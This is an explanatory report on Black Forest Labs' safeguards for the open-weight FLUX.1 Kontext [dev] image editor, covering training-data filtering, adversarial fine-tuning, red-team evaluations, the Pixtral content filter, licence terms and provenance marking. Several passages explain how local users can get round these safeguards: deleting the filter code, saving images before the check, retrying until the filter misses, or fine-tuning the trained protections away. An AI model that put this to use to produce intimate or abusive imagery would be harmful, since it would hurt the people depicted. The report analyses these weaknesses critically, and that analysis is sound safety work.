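# Black Forest Labs' Safety Measures for the FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] Release, June 2025

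## The editing model and the misuse of open image models before June 2025

FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] is an image-editing model made by Black Forest Labs (BFL), a company in Freiburg, Germany. A user gives it a picture and a written instruction, such as "change the colour of the car", and gets an edited picture back. On 26 June 2025 BFL published the model's weights, the 12 billion trained numbers that determine its output. Anyone can download open weights like these, run them on their own computer and modify them.

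A tool that edits photographs of real people can also put those people into sexual images. BFL's safety work on this release concentrated on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCII means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without their consent. CSAM includes synthetic images as well as photographs. BFL described training measures, tests and duties for users meant to prevent both. How much these measures can achieve depends partly on how the model works and partly on what people had already done with the company's earlier open models.

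### The company and its models

Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and Andreas Blattmann lead BFL, which VentureBeat described as a startup founded by the original creators of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's family of downloadable image generators. The team left Stability AI in the spring of 2024, according to The Decoder. BFL launched on 1 August 2024 with $31 million in seed funding and three models that generate images from text alone (Black Forest Labs, 2024). It offered the strongest, FLUX.1 [pro], only as a hosted service. It published the weights of FLUX.1 [dev] for non-commercial use, and those of the faster FLUX.1 [schnell] under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. The company argued that widely accessible models help research and "increase transparency, which is essential for trust and broad adoption".

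Editing came a few months later, when the hosting company fal (2024) began offering BFL's FLUX.1 Tools on 21 November 2024. One of them, FLUX.1 Fill, repaints the part of an existing picture that the user marks with a mask.

The Kontext family removed the need for a mask, so the user only writes what should change. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX.1 Kontext and the BFL Playground* (2025), dated 29 May, presented three versions. Kontext [pro] and Kontext [max] run only on hosted services, and both can edit pictures or generate them from text. The [max] version uses more computing power, follows prompts more closely and renders lettering better. Kontext [dev] is the downloadable version. In May, BFL gave it only to applicants to a private beta, "for research usage and safety testing", and four weeks later it published the weights.

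The release post, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, opens by claiming that all capable editing models had been proprietary until that day. This is a little generous to BFL, since the same post compares [dev] with two open editors, ByteDance's Bagel and HiDream-E1-Full. Human raters preferred [dev] to both in many categories. [dev] was new in being an open editor of roughly commercial quality that ran on consumer hardware.

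### How Kontext edits a picture

In the technical report, Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe the task as learning a conditional distribution:

p(x | y, c)

Here x is the output image, y is the uploaded image and c is the written instruction. The model learns which outputs are likely given y and c. If y is empty, the formula describes ordinary text-to-image generation.

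First, an autoencoder (a network that compresses pictures) turns each image into a sequence of tokens, blocks of numbers that each represent a patch of the image. The software then places the tokens of y directly after those of x. Each token carries its row and column, which preserve the image's layout, and a third coordinate that marks whether it belongs to the output (0) or the upload (1). The network processes the whole sequence together, so any patch of the output can draw on any patch of the upload.

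For training, BFL started from a FLUX.1 text-to-image checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one point in its training) and collected millions of examples that pair an image and an instruction with the desired result. The training software mixes the target image with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives z_t, t, y and c and predicts the difference ε − x, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make an edit, the software starts from pure noise and follows the predictions backwards, step by step, to a finished picture. The tokens of the uploaded photograph never carry noise, so the full original is available at every step.

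BFL made [dev] by guidance distillation. Image generators usually follow a prompt better if the software runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. Guidance distillation trains a second network to produce the exaggerated result in a single run, which saves computation. BFL also trained [dev] only on image-to-image work, meaning generation from words plus an uploaded picture. Batifol and colleagues say this was done to improve editing. It was not a safety measure, and it leaves [dev] specialised in the kind of task that starts from somebody's photograph.

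### A likeness from one photograph

Before models like Kontext, someone who wanted many convincing pictures of a particular person usually had to teach a model that person's face through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning a whole model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on. For a weight matrix W in the model, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the software uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 3,000 by 3,000 and the thin matrices have width 16, that means training 96,000 numbers instead of nine million. People can share the resulting small file and load it on top of the original model.

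*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025), a University of Oxford study, looked at what it took to make a LoRA of a real person. Guides for FLUX.1 recommended 20 to 30 pictures, though some of the most popular LoRAs had used around 200. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory was enough. The study's figure of 15 minutes for training comes from the title of a YouTube tutorial, so it is better read as a best case.

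Kontext needs one picture of a person and no training. The likeness comes from the input picture y, so the weights do not have to contain anything about that person, and BFL could not have protected private individuals by removing them from the training data. Batifol and colleagues cite IP-Adapter as an earlier training-free method, but claim that Kontext keeps the likeness better. They measured this with AuraFace, a face-recognition model that turns a face into a list of numbers, by comparing the numbers before and after an edit. Kontext scored higher than every competitor they tested. Over successive edits, the face also drifted more slowly than with OpenAI's GPT-Image or Runway's Gen-4.

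Human raters ranked [max] and [pro] highest for character consistency. BFL wrote in its release post that [dev] "excels at character preservation".

One demonstration in the technical report begins with a photograph of a woman whose face is partly covered. The first instruction removes the covering, the second moves her to a street in Freiburg, and the third adds snow. BFL intended this for storyboards, advertising and online shops, but the ability to keep a brand character consistent across edits also keeps a real person, such as a classmate, recognisable in an abusive image. The published failure cases include visible flaws after six consecutive edits and a reworded prompt that lost the subject's identity. These failures offer little protection, because an abuser may need only one edit and can retry as often as necessary.

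### Why published weights cannot be recalled

A company that hosts a model receives every prompt and uploaded picture on its own servers or its partners' servers. It can block a request, ban a customer or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these options for the copies that other people hold.

A notice added to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX.1 Tools* says that the company no longer supports two of the tools, Depth and Canny, on its hosted service. The open checkpoints remain available on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, where BFL could delete its own files but not copies posted by others. To download the original FLUX.1 [dev] from BFL's page, a user has to share contact details and accept the licence, but another user posted a copy of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 dev* "for those who don't want to make a throwaway account".

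Content filters have a similar weakness. A content filter is separate software that checks prompts, uploads or outputs and blocks prohibited ones. Customers of a hosted service cannot access the filter, but with open weights it runs beside the model on the user's own machine. The sample code on the model card for *FLUX.1 Kontext dev* passes an image to a checker and stops with an error if the checker flags it. A user can delete those lines and still have a working editor. Hawkins and colleagues say that filters for open models often fail because people can run the models locally without them.

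The only remaining safeguards are any that the developer has trained into the weights, which are at least present in every copy. But fine-tuning can change weights, so the Oxford researchers expected only limited benefit from stronger filtering of sexual material before training. BFL defends openness by calling weight sharing "fundamental to safe technological innovation". Outside researchers can examine a downloadable model far more thoroughly than a hosted one, but if they find a serious flaw, the developer can correct it only in the next release.

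### What people had built on the first FLUX.1 models

*Deepfakes on Demand* appeared as a preprint in May 2025 and was published at a conference in Athens that ended on 26 June, the day Black Forest Labs released Kontext [dev]. It is the best evidence from before the release of how people used open image models, including FLUX.1, to depict real individuals. The paper defines a deepfake as synthetic content of an identifiable person that looks authentic. It counts models made to produce deepfakes, not the images themselves.

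They first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where users share image models. They found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022. Four in five were tagged as LoRAs. Of the hundred most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the people in the top hundred were actors or musicians, but the tag also covered people who were much less well known. More than 1,000 models had tags that pointed to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. A single user had uploaded 975 of the models.

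About 5,000 of the models (14.5%) were tagged "sexy", while only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw". The low counts for the explicit tags are hard to interpret because Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to avoid those tags.

In the second part, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Flux or Stable Diffusion in their names. They excluded rarely used models and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, based on their names and descriptions.

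| | Flux | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 4,358 | 10,991 |
| Variants made for deepfakes | 1,271 (29%) | 810 (7%) |
| Deepfake variants on Civitai | 1,085 | 799 |
| Deepfake variants on Hugging Face | 186 | 11 |
| Downloads of deepfake variants on Civitai | 721,705 | 759,049 |
| Deepfake variants depicting women | 1,233 | 773 |

Flux accounted for 61% of the 2,081 deepfake variants but only 28% of the models examined. By December 2024, when the data ended, its deepfake variants had drawn nearly as many downloads on Civitai as Stable Diffusion's, although Flux had been public for only five months and Stable Diffusion for more than two years. That month, 44.3% of the Flux LoRAs on the site were meant to depict real people. About 96% of the deepfake variants in both families depicted women, and the study found no sign that any of the subjects had consented.

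Hawkins and colleagues also saw a jump in new "Celebrity" models in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 came out, and they suggest that the release made deepfake generators more accessible. The monthly counts do not separate models by base model, so they support this only through timing. The Flux share in the hand-labelled sample is firmer evidence.

The study has other limits, most of which Hawkins and colleagues state. For ethical reasons they generated no images, so they could not tell how many of these models actually produce NCII. Only 130 of the Flux deepfake variants met their criteria for sexual content, and all of those depicted women who work in adult entertainment. They relied on uploaders' tags and may have counted some models twice because they appeared on both sites. They also could not see models that people keep private or trade in closed groups, so the study contains almost nothing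 on CSAM. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which develops competing image generators, while working on the study. The paper discloses this, and the counts come from public data that others can check.

Kontext would make a census like this one less informative, because researchers can count LoRAs of named women on public websites but can't count the photographs of women that people edit on their home computers.

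### From a list of banned uses to a risk section

In October 2024, the model card for the original FLUX.1 [dev], the document describing the model's uses and limits, listed four technical limitations and eight prohibited uses, including exploiting minors in any way and creating "non-consensual nudity or illegal pornographic content". The card had no risk section and did not mention filtering of the training data, tests for misuse or content filters. Black Forest Labs may have done some of this work in 2024 without describing it there. Hugging Face recorded 1,076,308 downloads of the model in the preceding month and 6,168 adapters built on it, mostly small add-ons called LoRAs. The company had still not added a risk section to the card by July 2026.

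A written ban on sexual deepfakes was thus in force throughout the months the Oxford study covers, but BFL had no means of enforcing it on copies that ran elsewhere. The ban did not cover every deepfake, since a harmless picture of an actor might not fall under any of the eight items.

BFL published much more about its safety measures with Kontext [dev]. The risk section, which the chipmaker NVIDIA reproduces on its model page, covers training data filtering, further training against abuse, evaluations before release, content filters, provenance metadata, usage policies and monitoring. Some of this relied on a recent partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery online. BFL joined the foundation in March 2025, nearly eight months after the first FLUX.1 release and two months before it announced Kontext.

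## Training safeguards and misuse testing before the release

The claims in the model card's risk section are BFL's own, and neither NVIDIA nor Unsloth reports having checked them. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, posted an unmodified copy of the card with the weights.

According to the model card, Black Forest Labs (BFL) filtered the training data, fine-tuned the model against abuse and had outsiders test it. The card does not mention the private beta of [dev], for which BFL took requests by email. Because [pro] went on sale the day the beta opened, the beta could have influenced only the decision to release [dev]. Neither the card nor the release post reports what beta participants found or whether BFL changed anything as a result.

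### Filtering the training data

An image model is first pre-trained on a very large collection of captioned images, then adjusted in shorter stages called post-training. BFL says it filtered the pre-training data for "multiple categories" of "not safe for work" (NSFW) content, a label for nudity, pornography and similar material. It does not name the categories, the detection method or the share of images it removed. NVIDIA's page lists the training, testing and evaluation datasets as "Undisclosed".

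BFL worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known CSAM from the post-training data. Membership gave the company access to a list of more than 2.7 million hashes, according to the foundation's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025). A hash is a digital fingerprint that software computes from an image. If a training image's hash matches one on the list, the developer can delete the image without anyone having to look at it. The method works only for images that analysts have already found and catalogued.

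The card mentions this check only for post-training data. Kontext started from a FLUX.1 checkpoint whose pre-training may have ended before BFL joined the foundation and had the list. The NSFW filter would presumably have caught some of the same material. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a later post about its safeguards, lists known CSAM among the material the company removes from pre-training data as well.

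### Why removing known abuse images is not enough

Image generators can combine concepts they learned separately. A model that has seen astronauts and horses, but never the two together, can still draw an astronaut on a horse. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) applies this to the US legal definition of CSAM, which it splits into two concepts: a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model may learn both from lawful pictures and combine them, even if its training data contained no CSAM. A developer who wants to prevent this by filtering the training data therefore has to remove at least one of the two concepts entirely.

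Mistral AI, a French developer, describes the same risk in its child-safety commitments. BFL acknowledged it in its 2026 post, writing that filtering can help stop users "combining lawful features into an unlawful composite image".

Child-safety organisations such as Thorn recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. BFL instead filtered out the sexual content. This seems the better choice for an editing model, because a user can upload a photograph of a child even if the training data contained none. Filtering sexual content can also reduce NCII of adults, which filtering out pictures of children would not. But it helps only to the extent that it leaves the model poor at generating nudity.

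### What later experiments found about filtering

Creţu and colleagues tested the filter that Thorn recommends. They first compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in captioned images. The best method found 94% of the images with children but also wrongly flagged 35% of those without. In a dataset of billions of images, the 6% it missed would be millions of images.

They then trained image generators from scratch on two public datasets, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, with and without filtering. Since they could not lawfully or ethically generate CSAM, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked human raters whether the resulting pictures showed one. If a single prompt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

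1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The researchers measured difficulty as the smallest number of prompts that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. After filtering, it took at most 12 prompts, which corresponds to a success rate of 22 to 24% per prompt, so the filtered model was harder to misuse, but still not hard. The children in its pictures also looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered model. A short round of further training removed most of the added difficulty, and the researchers showed that further training can introduce a concept even to a model that was not trained on it before. They concluded that filtering children gives "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models".

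The second half of that verdict assumes someone willing to modify the model. Filtering did make a difference for a person who only downloads the weights and runs them. The study also used small text-to-image models and filtered images of children out of the training data, so it applies to BFL's filter only by analogy. A closer precedent is Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers excluded images with high NSFW scores from training. Creţu and colleagues cite later work that still obtained sexually explicit pictures from it.

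Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured the effect of unsafe training images more directly. The first author works at BFL, which also provided computing resources. The team trained the same text-to-image model seven times, changing only the training data. An image classifier labelled the training images as safe or unsafe across nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence and weapons. The team then tested each model with 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 that sought unsafe images.

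| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

Raising the share of unsafe images in the training data led to more unsafe output, though the effect levelled off after 5%. The proportion mattered more than the number, as the same 96,000 unsafe images led to an unsafe output rate of 20.6% among 7.9 million training images and 26.2% among one million. With harmless prompts, every model's rate stayed at around 1%, so filtering made a difference only when somebody was trying to get unsafe pictures.

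Some of this evidence supports BFL's approach. The training data affected nudity and sexual content more than any other category. Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the overall rate of unsafe outputs rose by about six percentage points a year, while the rate for nudity stayed flat. They think this is because developers filter sexual material and pay less attention to other unsafe content.

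The 16.6% in the first row is less encouraging, because that model was trained on no images that the classifier considered unsafe. To check whether the filter had missed some, the researchers kept only images that four different classifiers all rated safe, and the rate fell to 13.6%. It rose to 23.1% when they trained on real web images instead of the AI-generated ones used in the main experiment. It fell to 9.6% when they replaced the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, with one trained to avoid unsafe associations. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remaining unsafe outputs to the text encoder. In the revised version, which includes a further test of the encoder, they instead point to the image-generating network and its ability to compose unsafe pictures from safe ones.

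The study makes it unlikely that BFL's data filter was enough by itself, but its percentages are not estimates for Kontext. Its "unsafe" category includes weapons and disasters, its models took only text as input, and the team could not legally test for CSAM or NCII.

BFL could have filtered more strictly, but researchers disagree about how much that would have reduced image quality. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss after removing 1.2% of their images. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, argue that filtering throws away useful knowledge about lighting, composition and how objects interact. In their main experiment, a model trained only on permitted images covered less of the variety of real pictures than one trained on everything, with recall scores of 0.57 against 0.68 on one architecture and 0.56 against 0.71 on another. But they had declared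 869 of 1,000 image classes off limits. Both results could be right, since removing only a few images should barely affect quality. It is impossible to say where BFL's filter fell between the two without knowing how much it removed.

### Fine-tuning against abuse

After filtering, BFL carried out "multiple rounds of targeted fine-tuning" to inhibit "certain behaviors and concepts". The aim was to stop the model from producing CSAM or NCII, whether from a text prompt or an uploaded picture. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to a request even when it has the knowledge to fulfil it, whereas filtering only limits what the model learns.

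The technical report has one sentence on the subject, in which Batifol and colleagues write that their safety measures included "classifier-based filtering and adversarial training". The filtering probably refers to the training data. In safety work, adversarial training usually means training a model on the kinds of request an attacker would make, so that it learns not to comply. Elsewhere in the report, however, the phrase refers to a way of improving image quality while cutting the number of generation steps. The safety meaning is much more likely in this context, but the report does not describe the procedure or compare the model before and after it.

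Suppressing concepts in a finished model can damage its other abilities. Sundara Rajan and colleagues warn that this risk grows with the number of concepts a developer tries to remove, partly because the same units in a network contribute to unrelated concepts. BFL had only a few kinds of content to suppress, which should reduce the risk, although nudity is close to many things an image editor has to draw well, such as swimwear and ordinary skin.

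Later training can also weaken a safeguard by accident. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had passed as safe, and the unsafe rate rose in every case. For the model with no unsafe training images, it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that the models had become better at making realistic pictures, including unsafe ones. Kontext [dev] went through several stages after pre-training, including training on edits and the distillation that made it faster, and BFL does not say where the safety fine-tuning came among them. A safeguard that worked at one stage could have weakened by the next, so it made sense to test the model repeatedly.

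### The tests on 21 checkpoints

Black Forest Labs (BFL) says it tested the models repeatedly, both internally and through third parties. The third-party evaluations covered 21 checkpoints of [pro] and [dev] and concentrated on child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate imagery. Testers tried to elicit this material with text prompts alone and with uploaded images accompanied by text. BFL used the results to look for further improvements. A final third-party evaluation then tested the checkpoints BFL proposed to release, again with both types of input.

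The card reports that the final versions of both models showed "very high resilience against violative inputs", meaning requests for prohibited content, and that [dev] was more resilient than "other similar open-weight models" in these risk categories. On that basis BFL approved [pro] for its hosted service and the weights of [dev] for publication under a non-commercial licence.

The testing was reasonably organised. It included uploaded photographs, which are the main danger with an image editor, and covered the versions that BFL meant to release. But it is unclear whether content filters were running during the tests. The hosted [pro] runs behind filters, and [dev] comes with an optional one. The word "checkpoints" suggests that the testers used the models without filters, but the card does not say so. If a filter was running during the tests of [dev], the results would be little guide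 to how copies behave without it.

Because BFL trained [dev] only on editing, the model might fail to produce prohibited pictures from text alone either because of the safeguards or because it is weaker at generating pictures that way. Separate results for text prompts and uploads would at least have shown whether the model also resisted misuse on the editing tasks it was built for.

The card does not name the outside evaluator. One company that has tested FLUX models is ActiveFence, which sells safety services to AI developers. *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming*, an undated ActiveFence case study, describes how the company's specialists wrote "hundreds" of adversarial prompts for several FLUX releases. Before safety tuning, early checkpoints were susceptible to requests for sexually explicit images and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII),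 and every round of testing found critical risks. BFL used the findings for retraining. Alice (2026) published the same case study under its own name, with a quotation from BFL's Head of Responsible Development about the value of such partners.

The case study is marketing material, but it supports BFL's general account that outsiders found weaknesses and the company trained against them. It doesn't mention Kontext or give failure rates, so it doesn't show who tested the 21 checkpoints or how the final versions performed.

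### What the missing numbers would show

BFL published far more about how well Kontext edits pictures than about how well it resists abuse:

| | Editing quality | Resistance to CSAM and NCII requests |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | 1,026 image-prompt pairs, based on 108 images | Not stated |
| Models compared with [dev] | Bagel, HiDream-E1-Full and Gemini-Flash Image, among others | "Other similar open-weight models" |
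| Outside evaluator | Artificial Analysis | Not named |
| Result | Charts of scores for each task | "Very high resilience" |

The card also gives no threshold for release, such as a maximum failure rate that BFL would have accepted, so it is hard to know what result in the final evaluation, if any, would have stopped the release.

The number of prompts matters even if a model passes every test. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the testers tried 1,000 prompts on the final [dev] and none produced prohibited content. The true failure rate r could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of r at which a run of 1,000 clean results would have only a 5% chance of happening:

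(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.003

A perfect score would thus be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in a million similar attempts. With only 100 prompts, the bound would be about 3%, or 30,000 in a million. Testing 21 checkpoints does not lower these bounds, because results from an early version are weak evidence about the failure rate of the version BFL released.

Even that calculation is generous because it assumes real attempts resemble the test prompts. People who want abusive images can repeat whatever works and tell others about it. At a failure rate of 0.3%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

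The card's comparison with other open models is similarly vague. Its wording would fit failure rates of 2% for [dev] and 3% for its rivals, or 0.1% for [dev] and 30% for its rivals. In the first case, BFL would have released a better image editor with almost the same weaknesses as its rivals. In the second, publishing the weights would have added little to what abusers could already do with other models.

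BFL has good reason to keep the prompts secret, because a list of requests that nearly worked would help abusers. Publishing totals and failure rates carries much less of that risk. BFL seems to agree, since its February 2026 post on the FLUX.2 models names the testing company, gives the approximate number of prompts and identifies some of the competing developers.

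## What the release required of users: filters, provenance and enforcement

BFL released the weights of FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] under a non-commercial licence that it revised the same day. In the revision, BFL passed to users some of the work it does itself on its hosted service. Anyone who ran [dev] now had to filter its output or review it by hand, and follow any law on labelling AI-generated images.

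### The licence changes of 26 June 2025

The earlier licence, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, banned unlawful uses of the model and uses that violate other people's rights. It also banned users from removing "any security or protection" that BFL used with the model, but it did not require anyone to run a filter.

Black Forest Labs (BFL) announced in its release post that users of the [dev] models must apply content filters or manual review to prevent unlawful or infringing content. They must also follow applicable law on content provenance, the information attached to an image that shows how it was made. BFL clarified the list of prohibited uses, reworded its definition of a non-commercial purpose, and adjusted the indemnity, the user's promise to cover BFL's costs if somebody takes legal action over the user's conduct.

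The new duties may not have applied to everyone who already had the 2024 model. Under the old licence, a change bound the parties only if both signed it, although BFL could end the licence at any time by giving notice.

Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025), which carry the same date, apply to businesses that pay to run [dev] on their own servers. A business must either maintain filters that prevent the creation or spread of unlawful or infringing content, or make sure that pictures "undergo review" before it distributes them, publicly or privately. If someone sues BFL over the business's pictures, the business has to defend BFL and cover the claim, including when the complaint is that the business had no filter. BFL doesn't promise that its models will work with a customer's filter, but it reserves the right to make customers use filters and provenance controls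 that it chooses.

The review option has a gap because it requires a check only before distribution, whereas a filter has to prevent unlawful pictures from being created. Someone who chose review and kept every picture on their own computer would never have to check anything. The ban on unlawful use would still apply, but much of the harm from synthetic CSAM does not depend on sharing.

The terms also set no accuracy standard for the filter and don't say who should do the review. This can work for a company that handles customers' requests, because the company has a reputation and money to lose. It doesn't stop someone who makes abusive pictures at home, because they would be reviewing their own work.

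BFL's later terms keep the choice between filters and review. The licence for a 2026 model, *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md*, offers both options and adds that pictures must carry an AI-use disclosure where the law requires one. The *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, from August 2026, repeat the commercial clause almost word for word.

The reworded definition of non-commercial use worried people who sell their pictures. The old licence let them use outputs "for any purpose (including for commercial purposes)". On Hugging Face, Dodome's *Licence v-1.1 removes “commercial outputs” line* pointed out that the new version had dropped this sentence and asked whether freelancers could still use [dev] for clients. Another user thought the new text probably didn't restrict outputs, but called it ambiguous and urged BFL to clarify it. BFL kept a line on the model card allowing commercial use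 of outputs "as described in" the licence, which suggests it had not meant to withdraw the permission, but the licence's wording is what users found unclear. The position is clearer for paying customers, because Black Forest Labs' *Developer Terms of Service* (2025) expressly let them use outputs commercially.

### The filter supplied with [dev]

BFL put a filter in its code repository, so users did not have to build their own. The filter is a separate program based on Pixtral, a vision-language model from Mistral AI. Pixtral takes in pictures and text and answers in text, so developers can use it to check whether a picture contains something prohibited.

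The model card's sample code runs the filter after Kontext has finished an edit. The error message for a flagged picture ends with "Choose another prompt/image or try again."

By the time the filter checks a prohibited picture, the picture is already in the user's computer memory, and one extra line of code would save it before the check. Repeating a request can also get a prohibited picture past the filter, because the result is slightly different every time. The model card gives no error rate for the filter, but if it missed 5% of prohibited pictures, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

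The card's sample code originally loaded a different checker. Apolinário replaced it with the Pixtral checker in *Correct safety filter*. People who had already copied the old code would not have been running the filter BFL intended.

A developer called lucataco has packaged the filter as a web service, which may differ in detail from BFL's own version. The service looks for sexual content, copyright concerns and public figures, as aimodels-fyi explains in *A beginner's guide to the Flux-Content-Filter model*. According to Replicate's *flux-content-filter* page, the service takes a picture, a prompt, or both. It checks the prompt for copyright problems and public figures, and compares a score for sexual content with a threshold between 0 and 1. The default is 0.85, and whoever runs the service can change it. A higher threshold lets more pictures through.

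None of these categories exactly matches non-consensual intimate imagery. The filter may flag a nude picture of a classmate for nudity, but it cannot detect whether the classmate consented. The check for public figures does not cover private people. A picture that puts someone in underwear might score below the threshold even though it would humiliate them. The list also has no separate check for age, so the filter would have to catch synthetic CSAM as sexual content.

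Honest users have a practical reason to leave the filter off. The packaged version uses Pixtral-12B, whose 12 billion parameters take up 24 gigabytes at two bytes each. Black Forest Labs lists the main Kontext file at 23.8 gigabytes, so a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory cannot hold both models at that precision. Users can compress the models or load them one after the other, but compression may reduce accuracy somewhat, and swapping models slows every edit.

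### The same request on the service and on a home computer

If someone uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without her clothes, the checks depend on whether the request goes to [pro] on BFL's service or to a copy of [dev] on the user's computer.

| Stage | [pro] on BFL's service | Local copy of [dev] |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | BFL's filters check it | No check unless the user adds one |
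| Uploaded photograph | BFL's filters check it | No check unless the user adds one |
| Generation | Safeguards trained into the model | Safeguards trained into the model, unless someone has weakened them by fine-tuning |
| Finished picture | BFL's filters check it | The Pixtral filter or another one, if the user runs it, or manual review before sharing |
| Marking | Signed metadata | Only what the law requires |
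| Repeated attempts | BFL can notice the pattern and ban the account | BFL receives no information |

On the service, Black Forest Labs uses filters from Hive, an outside provider, for CSAM and NCII. Developers who build products on the service cannot adjust or remove these filters, but they can adjust BFL's filters for some other content, such as gore.

Using several checks helps because each examines something different. The photograph in this example is harmless by itself, so a filter that checked only uploads would find nothing to block. The written instruction reveals the purpose, but the user could disguise it, for instance by asking for a medical illustration. A filter on the finished picture doesn't depend on the wording. The sample code for [dev] includes only this last check.

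The *Developer Terms* cover BFL's service and businesses with a commercial licence for [dev]. Under them, anyone who uploads a person's likeness promises that they have obtained any consent they need, and a separate clause bans uploading pictures of people without their consent. This ban is BFL's most direct rule against the misuse of an editing model, because it forbids the upload itself, whatever the user then does with the picture. But BFL can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented, so it would usually learn of a breach only from a complaint.

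Some people use [dev] without downloading it. The model card lists companies such as fal, Replicate and Together AI that offer Kontext models on their own servers. These companies can filter requests as BFL does, but the card describes the Hive filters only for [pro] on BFL's service. People who use [dev] through another company depend on that company's filters. The standard commercial licence does not allow businesses to offer the model this way, so they need a separate agreement with BFL, which can then set further conditions.

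### Signed metadata and the law on provenance

BFL marks pictures from its own service using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The server attaches a record that BFL's model produced the picture, then computes a digital fingerprint of the picture and signs the record and fingerprint with a secret key. Other software can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the picture or the record since the signing.

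Signed metadata can help a victim prove that an abusive picture is synthetic, because a valid signature is good evidence that the picture came from BFL's service. It does not stop anyone from making such a picture. Screenshots don't preserve the metadata, and many websites strip it from uploads, so a missing signature is very weak evidence that a picture is real.

BFL could not have offered the same protection with [dev]. A program that signed pictures on a user's computer would need BFL's secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could put BFL's signature on any picture, including a real photograph. A business that runs [dev] on its own server could sign pictures with its own key, but BFL did not ask for this. Its licence and commercial terms both required users to follow any provenance law that applied to them. Commercial customers also had to agree not to present outputs as made by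 a human, but this rule did not require them to mark the files.

In June 2025 this clause required very little in the European Union or California, because the main law on marking AI-generated pictures had not yet taken effect in either place. The EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. It also requires businesses that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the pictures are artificial. Both duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The marking duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's picture. Some uses of Kontext, such as brightening a photograph, might qualify for this exemption, but using it to undress somebody in a picture clearly would not.

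California's AI Transparency Act covers companies that make generators with more than a million monthly users. These companies must put hidden markings in the pictures their generators produce, provide a free tool for detecting the markings, and require licensees to keep the marking function. The state postponed the law's start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

Both start dates had passed by December 2026, so the provenance clause could require much more of a business that offered an editing app based on [dev] than it had at the release. It still required almost nothing of private individuals, because the EU's disclosure duty does not apply to personal, non-professional use of AI and California's law is aimed at large providers. Both laws' marking rules therefore largely exclude the people most likely to make abusive pictures of someone they know, though other laws may forbid the pictures.

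### How BFL could enforce its terms

BFL has the most power over paying customers. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025) lists a commercial licence for [dev] at $999 a month for up to 100,000 images, plus one cent for each additional image. The company knows who these customers are, and the commercial terms let it order them to stop using a model and delete it. A business that has built a product on [dev] would have good reason to comply.

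BFL also receives regular reports from these customers, but they are of little use for safety. Black Forest Labs' *Technical Implementation & Usage* (2025) explains that the customer's own software reports how many pictures it has generated with each model, so that BFL can bill the customer. The sample report doesn't include prompts, pictures or the number of requests a filter blocked. In the reference code described in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX*, the user has to switch on this reporting, and only commercial users need it.

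BFL's contractual right to check payments is much firmer than its plan for checking filters. The *Developer Terms* allow the company to have an independent accountant inspect a customer's books after reasonable notice. The model card says only that BFL "may approach known deployers" of [dev] at random to verify that they have filters or manual review in place. It does not say how many deployers BFL expects to contact, what evidence they would have to show or what would happen to one that failed, and it reports no results from such checks.

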